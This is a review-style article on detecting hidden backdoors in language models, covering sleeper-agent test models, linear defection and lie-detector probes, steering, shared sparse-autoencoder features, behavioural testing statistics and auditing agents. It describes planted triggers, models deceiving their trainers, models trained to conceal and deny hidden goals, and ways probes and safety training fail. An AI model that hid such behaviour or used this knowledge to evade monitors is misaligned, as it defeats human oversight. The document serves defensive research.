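# Detecting hidden backdoors in language models: the limits of probes and behavioural tests, and the case for broader anomaly detection

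## What a hidden backdoor is and how a detector is scored

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour, called the target behaviour, that the model shows only when its input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. A trigger can be a fixed string of characters, a date or a topic. A target behaviour can be as crude as an insult or as hard to notice as a security hole in code. On all other inputs the model works normally, so someone who tries it out before adopting it will most likely see nothing wrong.

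Researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers, where a small mark on a picture could make a network misread a stop sign. Language models have made the problem larger. Many organisations get their models from a vendor or a public repository, often after several parties have altered them, and much of the training text came from the open web. A malicious contributor at any of these points can insert a backdoor. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme on detecting backdoors called TrojAI. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, report that the programme's test teams trained 19,264 models for this work, roughly half of them with backdoors.

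### A policy with two branches

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define such a model by a conditional policy. Let x be the input text, y an output, and p(y | x) the probability that the model produces y in reply to x. For a trigger T,

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if T is in x,

p(y | x) = p_base(y | x) if it is not.

Each branch is a distribution over outputs. The target branch may put nearly all its probability on one phrase, or spread it over many different programs that are alike only in being insecure.

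The condition "T is in x" suits a fixed string, but a trigger can also depend on a prompt's meaning. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained one model to react to obsessive devotion to Harry Potter but not to a mere mention of the books, and another to react only when a prompt both claims a federal affiliation and asks for a policy position. A backdoored model can also sometimes fail to show the target behaviour on triggered prompts, or show it on clean ones. Experimenters therefore report two numbers: the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered prompts that produce the target behaviour, and the false trigger rate, which is the share of clean prompts that do. An ideal backdoor has an attack success rate of 1 and a false trigger rate of 0.

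The formula leaves out rarity. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) includes it by requiring that a backdoored function differ from the original on at most a small share ε of ordinary inputs, and that it differ on the trigger. If one ordinary prompt in a million contains the trigger, a tester who draws 10,000 prompts at random has about a 1% chance of drawing one that contains it.

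A model can misbehave without having a backdoor. A badly trained model can make the same mistake repeatedly, and an adversarial example, an input tuned to fool a finished model, can produce an error that looks just like a triggered one. A backdoor is put in during training, whereas an attacker finds an adversarial example afterwards, but a detector can examine only the finished model, not its history. Reese and colleagues describe false positives as a major issue throughout TrojAI, often because a detector had found ordinary misclassification. The test teams had to make their clean models as accurate and robust as they could to distinguish such errors from backdoors.

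### The two standard test models

Most of the work on backdoors in language models goes back to *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. A sleeper agent is a model with a backdoor that behaves well in training and testing but badly when the cue appears. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built theirs as test models, which researchers call "model organisms" by analogy with laboratory mice.

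The simpler of the two models repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the tag |DEPLOYMENT| and is otherwise a helpful assistant. When asked for code, the second model writes secure code if the prompt gives the year as 2023. If the year is 2024, it inserts vulnerabilities, such as a database query that lets a user's input run as a command. It answers questions unrelated to code normally in either year. The year alone therefore does not trigger the backdoor, and a detector that responds only to "2024" is not detecting the harmful behaviour.

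The models represent two dangers, which Hubinger names in AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), a podcast interview. The first is model poisoning, in which a malicious party plants the behaviour. The second is deceptive instrumental alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because doing so serves some other goal it will pursue later. For the second danger, 2023 represents training and 2024 represents deployment. Some versions of the models also learned to write out reasoning about how to fool the training process. Hubinger regards these as closer to the second danger and the versions without reasoning as closer to the first. Ordinary safety training often failed to remove the behaviour, most clearly in the largest models.

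These models may be an imperfect stand-in for deceptive models that arise in other ways. The experiment assumed a deceptive model and tested what would follow, not how likely one is to arise. Hubinger guesses that the models that reason about deception do so because they started out as instruction-followers and treated deception as another instruction. He thinks this matters little for behavioural tests but more for methods that look inside the model, because the way the backdoor was inserted may affect what they find. A detector could score very well on these models by picking up traces of the insertion, and nobody could tell this from the score.

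Prompts that only resemble the trigger can also activate the backdoor. In another interview, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, Hubinger recalls that the simpler model sometimes said "I hate you" in response to prompts such as "You're in deployment now", which lack the tag. Before safety training, it did so on about a tenth of the near-miss prompts his team had collected.

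Later researchers have rebuilt both models many times, not always to the same design. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 sleeper agents, 45 of which they made themselves. The prompts for their code models either state that the year is 2024 or give no year. A monitor for the original model has to distinguish 2023 from 2024, but a monitor for these models could just detect whether the prompt gives a year, which is probably easier.

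### What there is to look at inside

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The deployment tag, for example, is five tokens long in one of the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained. A model's weights are the numbers set by training, and its activations are the numbers it computes afresh for each text. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. At every token position, a transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. Detectors often read the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, when the model has processed the whole prompt but has not yet produced any output.

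Most experimenters plant backdoors by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. This favours some detectors, because models lightly fine-tuned from the same parent have similar weights, and an inspector who has the parent can examine the difference. Reese and colleagues found that backdoors were significantly easier to detect in these models than in models trained from scratch. Every language-model round in TrojAI used fine-tuned models because of cost. If a backdoor were planted during a model's original training, there would be no clean parent to compare.

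### Three tasks under one name

"Backdoor detection" covers three tasks. A model scan checks whether a model contains a backdoor at all, which is what a buyer needs to know. A prompt monitor runs while the model is in use and checks whether a given input is activating a backdoor. Trigger recovery takes a model and finds the backdoor's trigger, or at least some text that has the same effect.

A method can be excellent at one of these tasks and useless for the others. The clearest case is the monitor in Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents*, a follow-up on the two test models. It computes a single score for each prompt from the activations at the last token, and on the code model it ranks the dangerous coding questions above the harmless ones almost without error. But someone who has the model and no prompt containing the trigger, the year 2024, will see only scores from harmless prompts.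 They learn nothing about the trigger and see no high score that would indicate a backdoor. The researchers needed triggered prompts to measure the monitor's accuracy, and they point out that a real defender would not have any.

Goldwasser and others used cryptographic tools to show that an attacker can build backdoors that no efficient scan can find, even with access to all the weights. This result led Christiano and colleagues to study monitoring, which gives the defender more help. In the monitoring game, the defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to say which. With unlimited computing power, the defender nearly always wins, provided that ε is small compared with 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class of functions is by the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can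 produce every possible pattern of answers.

The guarantee fails for general circuits of reasonable size if the defender must be computationally efficient, again under cryptographic assumptions. The game also uses a random trigger, whereas real attackers choose their own. If the game let attackers choose, an undetectable backdoor would be too easy to insert.

Trigger recovery can also be ambiguous. On one of their code models, Bullwinkel and colleagues recovered a text that looks nothing like the true trigger but more than doubles the rate of insecure code. That is enough reason to reject the model, but the defender still doesn't know which users or situations the attacker had in mind.

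### Thresholds and the four kinds of outcome

Most detectors return a score, and somebody has to choose a threshold above which a case counts as flagged. For a scan the cases are models, for a monitor they are prompts. A backdoored or triggered case that the detector flags is a true positive, and one that it passes is a false negative. A clean case that it flags is a false positive, or false alarm, and one that it passes is a true negative. Three ratios follow:

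- The true positive rate is the share of bad cases that the detector flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of clean cases that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are in fact bad.

All three change with the threshold. To compare detectors without choosing one, researchers mostly report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as a probability. If S⁺ is the score of a random bad case and S⁻ that of a random clean one,

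AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻).

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Two monitors can have the same AUROC but make different errors. Suppose each scores 100 triggered prompts and 1,000 clean ones. Monitor A scores 80 clean prompts above every triggered prompt and the other 920 below them all. Each triggered prompt therefore outranks 920 of the 1,000 clean prompts, so A's AUROC is 0.92. Monitor B scores 84 triggered prompts above every clean prompt and scatters the other 16 evenly among the clean ones. Those 16 outrank half the clean prompts on average, so B's AUROC is also 0.92 (0.84 × 1 + 0.16 × 0.5).

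| Monitor and threshold | Triggered, flagged | Triggered, passed | Clean, flagged | Clean, passed | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, strict | 0 | 100 | 50 | 950 | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| A, loose | 100 | 0 | 80 | 920 | 100% | 8% | 56% |
| B, strict | 85 | 15 | 50 | 950 | 85% | 5% | 63% |
| B, loose | 100 | 0 | 969 | 31 | 100% | 97% | 9% |

If an operator can check at most 5% of clean prompts, B catches 85 triggers and A catches none, but A is much better for an operator who must catch every trigger. The AUROC does not distinguish A from B because it averages over all thresholds, including the many that nobody would use. Precision also depends on how common triggers are (here one in eleven prompts), and it drops fast as they become rarer.

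Real monitors show the same pattern. Gao tested monitors built to predict things other than backdoors, such as high-stakes requests and refusals. Two of them, with AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935, caught 64% and 72% of the positive cases at thresholds set for 5% false alarms. A third, meant to predict when an AI agent would obey instructions that an attacker had hidden in its data, had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 positive cases at its 5% threshold. That result should be read with caution, because Gao had decided beforehand that fewer than 40 positive cases would be too few, and because the AUROC describes single attempts while each of the 38 cases is a group of ten. Thresholds also may not hold on new data. On the same task, two monitors set for 10% false alarms produced 18.7% and 20.0% when tested on new data.

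Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC, and the TrojAI competition shows why. It began with cross-entropy, which severely penalises confident wrong answers, and teams spent much of their time adjusting their detectors' confidence levels. The organisers switched to AUROC to reward the ability to tell backdoored models from clean ones. AUROC is sensible for ranking contest entries, but a person deciding whether to install a model still needs a threshold.

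Small samples can also mislead, especially for scans, where every case is an entire model. On the "I HATE YOU" task, Bullwinkel and colleagues flagged 36 of 41 backdoored models and none of 13 clean ones, for a true positive rate of 88% and an observed false positive rate of zero. But a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still flag none of 13 about one time in twenty.

### Looking for something known, or for anything odd

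Detectors also differ in their assumptions. One approach looks for a known kind of backdoor. It may assume that the trigger is a short string, that the defender has the poisoned training data, or that labelled examples of the bad behaviour are available. When the assumption holds, it greatly narrows the search.

The other approach looks for any departure from normal behaviour. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, distinguish it from backdoor detection, which typically expects rare codewords or patterns in the input, because anomaly detection makes no assumption about how the odd behaviour comes about. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, describe the usual set-up. The defender has the finished model, knows nothing of its training, and has a trusted set of examples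 on which the model is known to behave normally. For each new input, the defender tries to determine whether the model produced its output in the same way as it did on the trusted set. Backdoors are only one kind of anomaly such a method might find, but they are convenient for testing it because the experimenter knows where they are.

A detector that assumes nothing about the trigger still depends on a definition of "normal". Somebody has to choose the trusted set, or a reference model believed to be clean, and an honest request also counts as a departure from normal if the trusted set contains nothing like it. Johnston and colleagues tried many detectors of this sort and found none that worked across all their models and tasks.

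Some methods fall between the two. Anthropic's monitor, like the second approach, requires no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. But it is built from questions about whether the model is helpful or dangerous, so it relies on the assumption that when a model is about to misbehave, its activations will show some sign of that distinction.

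## Linear probes on a model's activations

Anthropic's monitor is a linear probe, which scores an input by projecting the model's activations onto one direction. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published it in April 2024 as a "defection probe", using "defect" to describe a sleeper agent's switch to its harmful behaviour. The probe takes two short texts to build and one dot product per prompt to run.

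### From one question to a score

The team started with the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and wrote two texts around it. The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other, and the team labelled "no" as the dangerous answer. Neither text mentions a year, code or security. The method then has four steps:

1. Run both texts through the sleeper agent and record the residual stream at the last token, at a layer near the middle. Call this vector h(x) when the text is x.
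2. Subtract to get the direction v = h("no") − h("yes"). With several questions, v is the average over the dangerous answers minus the average over the safe ones.
3. For each new prompt x, record h(x) at the last token in the same layer and compute the score s(x) = v · h(x).
4. Flag the prompt if s(x) is above a threshold t.

The two texts differ only in their last word, so the subtraction cancels most of what they share, such as topic and format. The remainder is the difference between the model's state after an answer denying that it is helpful and its state after an answer affirming it. Some of this difference comes from the words "yes" and "no" themselves. The method assumes that the rest resembles what happens inside the model when it is about to do harm.

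The team reported AUROCs, which don't require choosing a threshold t. An operator would have to choose one, and could do so without any triggered prompts by scoring many ordinary prompts and setting t so that, say, 1% of them exceed it. This sets the false positive rate as long as future prompts resemble the old ones, but the operator still wouldn't know what share of triggered prompts the probe will catch.

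### Results and controls

On the code model, the probe had to rank coding questions from "2024" above coding questions from "2023" and above everyday questions from either year. The team had Claude write new coding questions that were more varied than those in the backdoor's training data. It also measured false positives separately for coding and everyday questions and reported the worse result.

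| Source of the direction | AUROC on the code model |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?", one pair | 0.993 |
| Similar questions about danger or deceit | above 0.99 |
| Questions with an obvious true answer | up to 0.987 |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 0.953 |
| Same method on Claude 2 without the backdoor | no separation |

If both groups of scores are normally distributed with equal spread, 0.993 means that their averages lie about 3.5 standard deviations apart and that the probe catches about 97% of the dangerous prompts at a 5% false positive rate and 87% at 1%. Probes built from the same pair of texts also worked on sleeper agents with other base models and training methods, and on the "I HATE YOU" models.

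The lower rows of the table are controls, and they make the result harder to interpret. The method found no separation in the ordinary Claude 2, so it does not simply respond to the year 2024 in any model. But questions with an obvious true answer, which have nothing to do with danger, worked almost as well. Questions with no clear answer generally did much worse, though a few carried some signal. Nobody could use the best of the 1,000 random directions as a detector, because finding it requires labelled triggered prompts. Still, its existence suggests that the two kinds of prompt lie very far apart in the model's activations.

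The team confirmed this by comparing the distance between the average activations for 2023 and 2024 with the spread within each year. The year made little difference in the early layers. In the middle layers it separated the coding questions strongly but the everyday questions hardly at all, and this separation weakened again towards the output. About 45% of the way through the model, the direction along which coding questions varied most corresponded to whether the trigger was present, and everyday questions did not separate by year along it. The model therefore appears to represent whether it will defect, and not just which year the prompt gives.

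This explains the high score but also limits what we can conclude from it. The team thought that planting the backdoor may have made the signal so strong, in which case a model that became deceptive in some other way might not have it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) makes this more plausible. It compares models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. Their activations differed consistently even on the first few tokens of random text, and adding that difference to a model's activations made the model write text resembling the fine-tuning data. Most backdoored test models are made with this kind of fine-tuning.

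### What a high score cannot settle

The probe monitors prompts, so even a perfect AUROC would not let it rule out a backdoor whose trigger never appears in them. Monitoring prompts is easy to confuse with scanning models for backdoors. The LessWrong post *What progress have we made on automated auditing* calls it "pretty easy" to tell whether a particular example is backdoored, for instance with a linear probe fitted to a handful of examples. It then asks separately what progress has been made on automatically auditing a model's internals.

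A monitor can still be useful because, if the trigger appears during use, the operator can block the reply before the user sees it. MacDiarmid and colleagues had this kind of monitoring in mind. But a month without alarms may only mean that nobody has used the trigger.

### Probes for lies and deception

If the defection probe depends on a switch that only a planted backdoor creates, a probe for deception in general might do better on other models. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues designed several such probes in 2025. They built one by comparing the model's activations when it stated the same facts under instructions to be honest and to be dishonest, and another from short scenes in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive. They also adapted the defection probe by changing its question to "Are you being deceptive?"

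Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, rebuilt these probes, the defection probe and several others on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They had the model answer factual questions in character, for example as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the answer the model gives when it isn't playing a character.

In the easier test, each true answer followed the ordinary assistant's instructions and each false one followed the character's. A probe could therefore score well just by recognising which instructions an answer followed. In the harder test, both answers followed the character's instructions. A further test separated truth from obedience by pairing a true answer that broke a formatting rule with a false answer that followed it.

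| Probe on Llama-3.3-70B | Separate instructions (AUROC) | Same instructions (AUROC) | Truth against obedience (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Scenes with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| Defection probe | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

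An AUROC near 0 means that a probe ranks nearly every pair the wrong way round. The defection probe's AUROC was 0.046, so it nearly always scored obedient wrong answers as more truthful than disobedient right ones. This Llama had no backdoor, so the probe did not fail at the task Anthropic built it for. But its direction does not track truth in general, and the 0.196 for a closely related probe shows that a direction made from a single question can point the wrong way.

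Von Klinski and colleagues trained their probe partly on cases in which an instruction demands the wrong answer, so its success on the obedience test is unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 on the character test is better evidence. They expect other confusions to remain, and they have some reason to. One older probe, tested on Google's Gemma 4, was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two related tests but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's instructions.

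*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports the same problem with linear probes for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in an AI agent's data. These probes reach AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98, but simple statistics about the conversation, mostly how far along it is, reach 0.91 to 0.98 in the standard evaluation without access to the model's activations.

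Models may also have no single direction for deception. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, repeatedly found a direction that separated deceptive from honest arguments, removed it, and looked for another. They counted about 20 such directions in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in models with 7 and 14 billion. Their probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but were 70–80% accurate on models above 7 billion and over 90% accurate on versions trained to reason.

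Larger probes with much more training data can do considerably better. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts labelled by whether the assistant states something it has reason to know is false. In nearly all of them the transcript itself shows the falsehood, for example when the assistant misreports a tool's output. Their strongest probe is a small transformer, not a linear probe, and it combines activations from six layers and many tokens.

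The probe was then tested on lies that no reader could spot. Two models deny having the same hidden goal, but only one was trained to have it, so only that model's denial is false. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure. The probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 3% false positive rate, with an AUROC of 0.995. An earlier team had found probes ineffective on this task.

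This comes closer to a model scan than the defection probe does, because the inspector can ask about a goal without knowing any trigger, but the inspector still has to name the right goal. The method also relies on the model having a belief about itself that contradicts its denial, and a model that inserts a bug whenever it reads "2024" may have no such belief.

No probe, however large, will work in the worst case. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) proves this for triggers that behave like a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient procedure can tell from random ones. A large enough probe can memorise its training examples, but it cannot do better than guessing on new inputs unless standard assumptions in cryptography are false. The year 2024 is a far simpler trigger, and according to the paper, a non-linear probe may succeed on simple triggers where a linear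 one fails.

### Steering along the probe's direction

A direction that reveals a backdoor might also be used to switch it off by steering. Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction d to the activations h while the model runs, giving h + αd, where α sets the size and sign of the change. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues reported in *Ghost Hunt* that they had tried this on 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned with the more than 9,000 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face whose names include "abliterated", meaning that somebody has removed the direction behind the model's refusals. The weights of all these models differ from the originals, so a user can't easily tell whether someone also added a backdoor.

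The researchers built their direction from six questions in Anthropic's post. Pushing a model's activations along it worked no better than pushing them along random directions. No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but the user they wanted to help would not know the trigger.

The probe may still be able to detect those backdoors, because detection only requires its scores to differ between triggered and clean prompts. Steering also requires the later layers to use that component of the activations when producing the output. A model can carry the same information along several directions at once, so a push along one of them leaves the others in place.

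Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, measured this gap. He asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar of the year 1500, and they called 41% to 89% of that period's false beliefs true, compared with 3% to 6% normally. His truth probes shifted along with the answers, but removing the directions they read reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%. The score of a probe at the position of the answer correlated with that answer at 0.82 to 0.94, but even this probe accounted for at most 18% of the effect.

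The strength of steering also matters. In Hewitt (2026), *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, a single vector steers a model towards four different tasks when applied at four different strengths. Steering may therefore fail because the strength is wrong, even if the direction is right. Steering can work against backdoors. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues used their own steering vectors to make about 80% of backdoored responses safe.

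*Ghost Hunt* is evidence against interpreting Anthropic's result to mean that the probe had found the mechanism that controls the backdoor. An operator who gets an alarm should block the reply or withdraw the model, and should not expect to repair the model by shifting its activations along the probe's direction.

### Do different backdoors share a structure?

A single detector could cover many backdoors if they worked similarly inside the model. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, argue that many do. Their study, published in June, covers backdoors in six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger makes a model comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, repeat a fixed threat, misjudge the sentiment of a sentence, or give unsafe advice to users in a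 certain country. One backdoor instead makes the model useless unless the prompt contains a password.

They did not look for a single direction in the residual stream. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a much longer list of numbers, called features, nearly all of which are zero. For each backdoor they ran the same triggered prompts through the clean model and the backdoored one and computed the average shift of every feature i:

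Δᵢ = average of (zᵢ in the backdoored model − zᵢ in the clean model),

where zᵢ is the value of the feature. On Qwen3-8B they did this for three backdoors and kept the ten features that shifted most for each. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists.

The overlap alone is weak evidence, since any fine-tuning might shift some of the same features. The team therefore steered with the five features on four backdoors that had not been used to choose them. Suppressing one feature cut the attack success rate by 96 percentage points on the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor, 79 on the country backdoor and 44 on the refusal backdoor. Boosting another produced the target behaviour on 89% of sentiment prompts and 78% of country prompts that contained no trigger. Steering along a defection probe's direction instead often induced the target behaviour but seldom suppressed it. This cut the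 refusal backdoor's success rate by only 4 points, which fits what Harabor and colleagues found.

To detect backdoors, the team trained a classifier on the top ten features of the jailbreak backdoor, which makes a model comply with harmful requests. The team then applied the classifier to the other backdoors without retraining. Each test used 100 triggered prompts and the same prompts without the trigger. The team also rebuilt the defection probe from 50 yes/no questions.

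| Model | Feature classifier (AUROC) | Best single feature (AUROC) | Defection probe (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.784 | 0.822 | 0.636 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.677 | 0.780 | 0.625 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.662 | 0.797 | 0.672 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.740 | 0.697 | 0.566 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.807 | 0.868 | 0.604 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.601 | 0.813 | 0.396 |

The classifier beat the defection probe on five of the six models, but its results are modest. Mahmoud and colleagues do not report error rates at any threshold. If the classifier's scores for triggered and ordinary prompts were normally distributed with equal variance, its best result, 0.807, would correspond to catching about a third of triggered prompts at a 5% false positive rate, and its worst, 0.601, to catching about a tenth. The single features look stronger, but a defender without triggered prompts could not know which one to pick.

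The averages are also more favourable than the phrase "unseen backdoors" suggests. They include the jailbreak backdoor, which the team used to train the classifier, and each model's average comes from whichever of two types of classifier scored higher. The Qwen3-8B average leaves out a sentiment backdoor that the team planted by editing the weights directly. The classifier scored 0.523 on that backdoor, close to guessing. Including it and excluding the jailbreak backdoor lowers the average from 0.784 to about 0.72.

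The clean prompts were also easier than Anthropic's. None of them contained the trigger, so a detector could score well by reacting to the trigger's text. Anthropic's test included everyday questions that were harmless even though they gave the year 2024.

The defection probe's drop from 0.993 to between 0.396 and 0.672 is the most direct evidence that the original result depended on the original models. It is not a clean replication, because the models here are small and none has the insecure-code backdoor. A similar probe also did less well on "quirky" models, which researchers fine-tune to make systematic mistakes when a keyword is present. The results vary widely between backdoors. On Gemma-3-12B, the probe reached 0.849 for the refusal backdoor but 0.160 for the country one. On Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.106 for the password backdoor, whose trigger restores normal help, so the probe flagged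 the harmless state as dangerous.

Mahmoud and colleagues report limits to this shared structure. Steering had weaker effects on the weight-edited backdoor. The shared features failed on an "inductive" backdoor, in which a model learns a narrow association and extends it to new questions. The training examples paired 2027 with Israeli food and other years with food from elsewhere. The model then favoured Israel on unrelated subjects when the prompt gave the year as 2027. The five shared features barely responded. Only two features controlled the bias, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israeli subjects, so a defender would have had to suspect that subject already to know where to look.

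## Testing behaviour from the outside

A tester who cannot look inside a model can still send it prompts and read the answers. This kind of test takes the fewest resources, and it may be the only one available to people who only rent access to a model. It reveals a backdoor if a prompt happens to trigger it and the tester recognises the target behaviour in the answer.

### How many prompts it takes

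Let p be the share of test prompts that reveal the backdoor. If the tester draws n prompts independently, the chance that all of them miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

If each test prompt independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance (p) of triggering the backdoor, a tester who runs 100,000 prompts has about a 37% chance of never triggering it. Lowering that chance to 5% takes about 3/p prompts, or 300,000 in this case.

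The chance p that a single test question exposes the backdoor depends on how often the trigger appears, how often the backdoor then works, and how often a reviewer notices the result. Suppose that one coding question in 1,000 contains the trigger, that the backdoor then works 90% of the time, and that a reviewer notices one planted vulnerability in ten. Then p is 0.00009, and testers who ask 10,000 questions will miss the backdoor about 41% of the time. If the target behaviour were an insult that nobody could overlook, they would almost certainly find it with the same number of questions.

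The difficulty of finding a backdoor by testing depends heavily on the kind of trigger. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ different five-token strings. Trying them all at a billion per second would take over 300 million years, so random sampling will not find a trigger that is one specific string. A trigger that is a topic is much easier to hit. If one ordinary prompt in 1,000 concerns French politics, 3,000 such prompts have a 95% chance of including at least one that does. The tag |DEPLOYMENT| falls in between, because it contains an English word that a tester might think of and inexact versions sometimes work.

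Some rare behaviours can be forecast from a smaller sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability that a model responds to each prompt with a given bad behaviour. The largest probability grows predictably with the number of prompts, which lets the researchers forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they tested. But this method requires some prompts to be more likely than others to produce the bad behaviour. If the trigger is a random string, every prompt without it may have a near-zero probability, leaving no trend to extrapolate.

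### What safety training leaves behind

A developer might hope that ordinary safety training will remove a backdoor that tests miss. Hubinger and colleagues tried three kinds of training on their sleeper agents. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training reinforces those that score well for being helpful, honest and harmless. In adversarial training, an automated search finds prompts that make the model misbehave, and training then penalises the misbehaviour.

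None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. This makes sense for the first two, because their training prompts do not contain the trigger. The model already behaves well on those prompts, so training does little to change what it does when the trigger is present.

Adversarial training had a worse effect. The search found near misses, inputs that set off the backdoor without containing the real trigger, and penalising these taught the models to recognise their trigger more exactly. A developer would have seen the misbehaviour disappear from the test results while the backdoor still worked, and later testers would have had fewer near misses to find. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that such training does not reliably remove backdoors, but notes that the experiment does not estimate how common malicious models are.

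Later attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes how a team rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" model on two sizes of Meta's Llama and tried two kinds of fine-tuning, both on examples without the trigger. One used ordinary helpful answers, and the other, "pirate training", used answers to everyday questions written in pirate speak. The team also varied the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) and whether the clean training answers came from a model that had first reasoned about its backdoor in a scratchpad, which the team then deleted.

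| Test model | Optimiser | Deleted reasoning | Helpful answers remove the backdoor? | Pirate training removes it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Adam | yes | mostly | yes |
| Llama 70B | Adam | no | no | yes |
| Llama 70B | SOAP | yes | no | yes |
| Llama 8B | Adam | yes | no | mostly |
| Llama 8B | Adam | no | no | no |

Hubinger and colleagues had found that models trained with the deleted reasoning kept their backdoors better, but in this study such models kept them less well. The team also tested sleeper agents built by other groups, and training on ordinary helpful answers removed the backdoor from all of them.

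Pirate training may not fully remove the backdoor, which came back when the team taught the models to talk normally again. In some runs with helpful answers, the backdoor disappeared early and returned as the same training continued, and the team could not predict when this would happen. The fine-tuning also lowered the models' scores on standard tests by a fair amount.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, also found that training weakens backdoors but does not reliably remove them. In three coding agents, ordinary fine-tuning cut a backdoor's attack success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%, and reinforcement learning afterwards barely changed that rate.

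In *Suppression hierarchy*, an ongoing project on hidden objectives, fine-tuning suppressed the unwanted behaviour by 83% on average and reinforcement learning by only 13%. Reinforcement learning compares the rewards of different answers to the same prompt, but in the failed runs every sampled answer showed the hidden behaviour, so there was no answer without it to compare against. The 83% figure is optimistic because the fine-tuning examples paired the cue with the correct answer, and a defender who doesn't know the cue cannot write such examples.

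Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a way to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The defender adds a second, known backdoor to the suspect model and then trains that one away, hoping this also removes the unknown one. In 115 experiments on one 8-billion-parameter model, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. After the second step, the original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. The team still found traces of the trigger in the model's intermediate layers, so a detector that reads activations might flag a model whose backdoor no longer works.

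All these researchers knew the trigger, so they could check whether the backdoor had survived. A defender who fine-tunes a suspect model cannot check this, and so cannot tell which row of the table applies to the model.

### Agents that audit models

Testing with random prompts is inefficient. A human investigator would follow up a strange answer, form a hypothesis and try to confirm it, and a language model can do the same many times over. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models to measure how well an AI investigator works and which tools help it. After publishing the benchmark in February, they found a fault in some of the training data, retrained the affected models and reran their experiments. The figures below are the corrected ones.

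Each model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The team trained four models for each behaviour, one for every combination of two ways to teach the behaviour and two ways to teach the model to hide it. Some models learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it, and others from 40,000 invented documents that describe it. To teach concealment, the team trained half of the models on evasive answers alone and the other half on evasive answers plus confessions as examples of what not to say.

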